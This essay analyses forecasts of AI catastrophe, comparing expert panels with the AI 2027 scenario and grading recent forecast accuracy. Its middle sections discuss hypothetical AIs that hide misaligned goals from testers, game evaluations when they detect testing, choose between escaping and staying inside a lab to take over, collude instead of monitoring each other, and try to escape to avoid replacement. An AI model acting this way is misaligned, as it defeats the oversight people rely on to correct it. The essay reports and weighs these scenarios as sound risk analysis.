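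The calculation is rough, partly because it leaves out the moderate scenario, to which the economists gave the highest odds (47%). Their odds imply a risk of 3.1% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 6.9% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. The calculation also combines medians that may come from different people. For example, if half a panel gives rapid progress a 5% chance and thinks it carries a 2% risk, while the other half gives 41% and 18%, the averages are 23% and 10%, which multiply to 2.3%. But the average of each person's own product is 3.7%, because the people who think rapid progress is more likely also think it is riskier. The true figure for LEAP could easily be a few percentage points higher than 3.8%, though the risk if progress is rapid would still be 10%.

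### The gap that remains

Comparing this with the scenario writers' views requires distinguishing an AI takeover from mass death. LEAP counted deaths, so a takeover that everyone survived wouldn't meet its definition, while a war or pandemic caused by AI could meet it even if no AI took power. Even in *AI 2027*, the takeover and the mass death are more than two years apart. Lifland told Filan that people pass the point of no return in late 2027.

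The writers' views on each part are known only roughly. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo said that under current conditions it was "more likely than not" that AIs would turn on us. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AIs would then kill everyone at less than 50%, and recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Taking about half for each gives

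0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This 25% was reconstructed from two people's remarks, and neither has endorsed it. It may be too high, since AIs could turn on people and lose. It may also be too low, because "more likely than not" means any probability above 50%, and because extinction is a much stricter test than the death of one person in ten.

With these figures, the gap is about 21 percentage points (25% against 3.8%), and assuming rapid progress is certain closes six of them. Timing explains more of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, because that assumption multiplies the typical expert's risk by 2.6 and leaves a factor of 2.5. So between half and 70% of the gap doesn't depend on whether rapid progress comes by 2030. Some of that remainder may still reflect differences in capability, because superintelligence in *AI 2027* goes well beyond LEAP's rapid scenario. But LEAP's forecast runs to 2100,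 which leaves 70 years after 2030 for AI to improve further.

Timing explains even less of the disagreement about the next few years. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put his personal odds of an AI takeover at about 10% within a year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take precautions (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He defines a takeover as a world where AIs with their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the American military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

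He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Dividing one estimate by the other,

0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.30

suggests that he gives such an AI about a 30% chance of taking over before the year is out. Even if only half of such takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, that would be a 15% risk. LEAP's median expert gave 1% by 2030, on the assumption of rapid progress. Christiano is describing a more powerful AI than LEAP did, and he is one person, but the two estimates are too far apart for a difference in dates to explain.

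### Whether training produces hostile goals

The deadly ending of *AI 2027* depends most on misalignment, which is also one of the scenario's least quantified steps. The team had a timelines model but no equivalent for alignment. Lifland told Filan that misalignment was the team's median view from the start, and that he was "generally confused" about the chance of avoiding it.

In the team's scenario, the AI begins by flattering people, without any plan to deceive them. It then develops drives toward outcomes that people don't want. The company notices and tries to train these drives out, but only partly succeeds, and eventually the AI thinks deliberately about how to mislead its developers.

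An optimist can reply that developers can intervene at each of those stages by testing the AI, catching bad behaviour, changing the training and testing again. Lifland accepts this way of framing the problem, in which one lists the goals that training could plausibly produce and asks how far the developers' methods narrow the list. He has sketched a simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. But he thinks such a model is of little use until someone can estimate how much each method narrows the list, and he doesn't know how to do that.

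Christiano expects better grading of AIs' work to help for the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control. Several poor approaches might still add up to a good one. If three methods each had a 40% chance and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

The tests probably aren't independent, because an AI that can hide its goals from one may be able to hide them from the others.

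Filan also objected that if people find it so hard to align a smarter AI, Agent-4 should have trouble aligning its successor too, and the plot depends on Agent-4 succeeding. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related, and pointed out that Agent-4 slows its other research to give itself more time. But he guessed that it puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. Its task may also be easier, since it might only need to pass on goals that an AI already has, while people are trying to instil new ones. This is plausible for an AI that far ahead of people, but less so for one only slightly better than they are.

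### Whether warnings bring correction in time

LEAP's panellists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to make governments impose safeguards before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. That would explain how a forecaster can expect a deadly accident by 2050 and still put the chance of a catastrophe at only a few per cent.

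Kokotajlo replies that the most dangerous failures may give no warning. An AI that understands its situation could realise that its goals differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Repeated testing makes most technologies safer by exposing faults, but it might not expose this one. Christiano made a similar point in Toronto. AIs can already tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

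Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain, unlike the machines in many older stories about dangerous AI, which escape. Lifland thinks escape would usually be a bad plan, because an escaped AI couldn't improve as fast as rivals inside the leading companies, which own most of the advanced chips. It might also get caught, which would unite people against it. By staying, Agent-4 gets the company's computing power and, later, the government's trust. If Lifland is right, the AIs with the best prospects of taking over are the least likely to cause an alarming incident beforehand.

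However, this assumes that every earlier AI is just as patient. A weaker system might try to escape because it expects its developers to replace it, which Lifland considers the best argument for escaping. If it failed, the attempt would provide the warning that the optimists are counting on.

A warning also has to lead to action. Christiano argued that an AI could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI was the problem or a government or company was abusing it. The timing could be tight even without this interference. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and LEAP's typical expert gave only a 25% chance that a major government would restrict a release by 2028. Government action in 2030 would be too late on Kokotajlo's timeline, though early for someone who expects AGI in 2050.

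### Whether several AIs would check one another

*AI 2027* depicts one company well ahead of its American rivals. Lifland told Filan that this reflected how things looked in early 2024, when the team began writing, and that he now expects a closer race. With several leading companies, one company's AI could monitor another's for misbehaviour, and a government wouldn't have to rely on a single adviser.

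How much this helps depends on whether the AIs are likely to be misaligned together. If three AIs each have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If their misalignment has a shared cause, such as a training method that every company uses, that chance could be as high as 50%. Lifland said he was very unsure how strong this correlation is, and unsure whether three misaligned AIs would cooperate, which would depend on how similar their goals were. An aligned AI would also still have to convince people that its rival was lying.

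Large numbers of AIs provide few independent checks if most are copies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that one to five companies, each running a million copies of its few smartest models, would amount to "basically 10 minds".

Filan raised a more hopeful argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. AIs with different goals will need to trade, so they will want something like property rights. If people's property is part of the same system, the AIs have a reason to respect it, because any AI that robs people for being obsolete sets a precedent that a better AI could later use against it. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so the most advanced AIs might have no successors to fear. Filan answered that reaching those limits could take a very long time. For Lifland, the speed of change matters more. In a fast takeoff, one government, company or AI may be able to settle the future by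 itself before any stable system of trade has formed. He accepted that slower takeoffs are plausible, and Assadi's argument is much stronger in those.

### Whether a takeover would kill people

An AI that had taken control might kill people as a side effect of industry. If it covered the Earth in factories and power plants, the heat alone could make the planet uninhabitable. Lifland thinks such an AI would need very few of its resources to keep people alive somewhere, so even a slight concern for them could be enough to make it do so. It might also spare them as part of a bargain with aliens who care about humans, even if it could never contact those aliens and had to infer what they wanted.

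Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. Sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and cost it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to pay that price, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. It might be too impatient, for example, or never get around to such a minor goal. That gives

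0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Killing could also help an AI to seize power or to keep it, and a few AIs might actively want people dead. Altogether, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

These figures also say something about LEAP's threshold. If *q* is the chance that more than 10% of people die, the average share who die can't be higher than

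q × 100% + (1 − q) × 10%

For this to reach 50%, *q* must be at least 44%. So although Greenblatt thinks extinction is unlikely after a takeover, his views imply close to even odds of a disaster on LEAP's scale, provided the deaths come within five years.

One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little, reasoning that developers who had managed to instil any real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Using 15% instead of 85% for that chance cuts the 68% to 12%, so the estimate depends mainly on a guess about the motives of an AI that nobody has built. Competition between AIs could help prevent a takeover, but it might also make one deadlier because, as Greenblatt notes, an AI that paused to protect people might fall behind others racing to expand.

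Even if people survived, the outcome would be bad because they would have permanently lost control of their future. LEAP's question doesn't measure this fear, because a panellist who expects people to survive under AI rule and one who expects people to stay in charge could both answer 1%.

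## Which have been more accurate so far?

Many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked, although forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot. Most tournament participants and panellists underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the pace, and its predictions of how governments and the public would react were further off.

### The tournament's first answers

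By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four of them, AI did much better than most participants had expected:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
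| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which favours the experts by roughly 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement in language models after 2022 probably caused all four. If so, they count as little more than a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

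Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts were more optimistic about technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and in AI that optimism happened to be justified.

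Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Using the group's median instead of one person's forecast improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

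### The panel against events

LEAP's experts began forecasting in mid-2025, with the tournament's surprises behind them, and many of their forecasts were still too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared several of them with events. The table combines results from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with the panel's published medians:

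| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

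The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues reported that only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that score more than three years early. The experts also underestimated progress on the very hard programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026, but Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

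The time-horizon forecast was too cautious even by the standard of past trends. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and 255 days of the year remained. Suppose that this horizon doubles as often as METR's main measure, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and every 197 days since 2019. Then

1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours

1.5 × 2^(255/197) ≈ 3.7 hours

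The typical expert forecast 3.4 hours, which was below both trends and so implied that progress would slow down. Todd had forecast six hours, close to the faster trend. As in the tournament, the panel would probably have been more accurate if it had extended the recent trend instead of relying on judgment, though the year isn't over and long horizons are hard to measure.

Todd also made forecasts that were too low, and gives two reasons. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often split the difference between the faster and slower trends. Second, Todd treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When AI improves steadily, a score tends to take about as long to double from 2% to 4% as it later takes to double from 10% to 20%, so early progress looks deceptively slow.

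Todd chose which questions to discuss, and the easiest to check are those where something has already happened. A forecast that AI will transform medicine by 2040 could still prove too high. Forecasters aren't always too cautious. When Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament, it found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

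According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, predicting progress slightly too early. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd worked out this rule afterwards, and it isn't a guide to predictions about the 2030s.

### A prize problem, and what counts as solving it

In mid-2025, LEAP's organisers asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress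 Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert gave a 60% chance, though a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%.

AI solved two Millennium Prize problems before the end of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, along with a proof that a computer can check (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

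OpenAI says its model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a result that surprised even the company. It had set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and one of its researchers said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

AI researchers had been further off than the panel. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The median in the 2023 survey had been 2050, so the typical forecast had moved slightly further away, less than two years before the first solution. The 17 people who answered a related question at Metaculus (2024) gave a median of December 2035, but that question was stricter because it required an AI to find the solution independently and a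 peer-reviewed journal to publish it.

LEAP's question is formally still open, however. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is "no". If people claim only that AI helped, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have been produced without it.

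The Clay Institute recognizes a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have accepted it. Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. For the one problem already solved, seven years passed between publication and the Clay Institute's announcement. A similar delay now would last until 2033, so the answer for 2030 would also be "no".

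The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", though its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the process "deliberately unhurried". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the Riemann proof but described the road to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. That shouldn't matter for LEAP, because the organisers asked about the solution, not the prize money.

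A panellist who gave 20% for 2030 could therefore earn a good score even if they had badly underestimated AI. Mayland suspected that the small print had lowered other forecasts, and the low numbers may have been sensible for panellists who had read it. The small print is a weaker excuse for the 60% given for 2040, because that forecast allowed 15 years for both the mathematics and the paperwork.

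### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The organisation AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They were therefore closer to the writers of *AI 2027* than to the typical LEAP expert. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

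| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
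| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well. They had some help from OpenAI's announcement of o3 while the survey was open, since o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. One-year forecasts are also easier than the five-year forecasts LEAP's panellists made.

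Revenue was the largest surprise. The $4.7 billion figure was out of date, and the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The same people overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so they did not consistently underestimate AI's effects.

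The forecasters also predicted changes in OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both rose. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise, but it did too. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give much useful help to people without expert training.

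### How *AI 2027* grades itself

*AI 2027* has no probabilities in its text, so nobody can score it the way the Institute scored the tournament. Its writers instead compare the pace of real events with the pace in the story. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes six months in the story takes a year in reality. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the pace for 2025 at about 65% of the story's.

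The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category, which gives a lower grade of 58–66%, because it considers computing power a less useful sign of progress than the other categories.

The story clearly overestimated progress on software benchmarks. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The growth of METR's time horizon was either on schedule (104%) or well behind (66%), depending on whether it is compared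 with a typical run of the team's 2025 model or with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

To turn the pace into dates, count from the story's publication in April 2025. The story's takeoff begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027, and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the pace:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the future, so it moved its estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

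By August 2026 the team put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise came from new data, but the team had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including one of the worst misses, the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The two grades therefore aren't strictly comparable. By September, revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which has the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year that month. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion a year.

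The team acknowledges larger errors in the plot. In the story, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. By August the team had seen no sign that the government had merged companies' projects or made computing power a top priority. The team said its biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, though it wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The race among American companies was also closer than predicted. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

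These misses matter to the scenario's ending, in which OpenBrain's oversight committee keeps using Agent-4 because a determined Chinese rival is two months behind. If China is less committed to the race, American leaders would have less reason to take that risk, though a close race between American companies could create similar pressure.

### How much a self-awarded grade is worth

The same people wrote the predictions, chose which to count, and in some cases estimated the "actual" value. Their measure of how much AI speeds up software research was behind schedule largely because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. They later estimated that AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it did at the start of the story.

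Then in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the speed-up in AI research due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related measure had been well behind the scenario in August. AI research may have accelerated that much, but METR warned that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so the change may be due as much to uncertain measurement as to faster research.

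An outside reader gave the early months a similar grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that almost all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. The story was only four or five months old, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 80% of the predicted pace. But some of those early predictions were easy. The AI Futures Project itself marks a passage about how companies train their models as already true at publication.

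Most of the writers expected the real world to move more slowly than the story, so a pace below 100% doesn't count against their beliefs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". At a pace of 75%, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some of the other writers' medians were in the early 2030s. Events have therefore kept up with Kokotajlo's median so far and moved faster than some of the other writers expected.

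### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay has a similar record. In March 2026 one reader used Anthropic's Claude to check its main claims against the evidence, and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. Revenue was the clearest miss in Claude's assessment. Aschenbrenner had expected annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure then was $60 billion. Another reader thought that an error of less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't so bad.

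Another reader rated the essay on track for AI's abilities, growth in computing power and company investment. The reader marked one prediction wrong, that openly available models would fall far behind, because Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the best.

Readers of Claude's evaluation objected that it paid too little attention to the essay's central political claim, an arms race between the United States and China. They saw little sign of one. Chinese companies had become more competitive but spent little by American standards, and the Chinese government was delaying imports of advanced Nvidia chips. The person who had requested the evaluation then added a section on China. The evaluation is a much weaker test than the tournament, because Aschenbrenner gave few probabilities and an AI did most of the grading. Still, both his essay and *AI 2027* were more accurate about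 technology than about the Chinese government.

### Recent accuracy and long-range risk

So far, forecasters' accuracy about AI's abilities has not helped to identify whose estimates of extinction to trust. The Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The small difference favoured those who expected it later, but it could easily be due to chance.

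One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, one of the developers of the GATE model. Erdil expects AGI to be decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. High scores in 2026 are therefore evidence against forecasts of low scores, but only weak evidence against Erdil's AGI timeline.

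Events can also favour one forecaster over another only where their predictions differed. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI 2027* the robot economy doesn't take off until 2028, so ordinary growth in 2026 fits both its story and the economists' forecasts. None of these groups expected AI to have killed a tenth of humanity by now, so the absence of such a catastrophe doesn't favour the superforecasters over the scenario writers.

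The accuracy of past forecasts of AI abilities bears on risk indirectly, because forecasters who now expect faster progress should usually become more worried. But the scenario writers' much higher risk estimates also depend on beliefs about AI's goals and human control that no benchmark has tested.

The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91).
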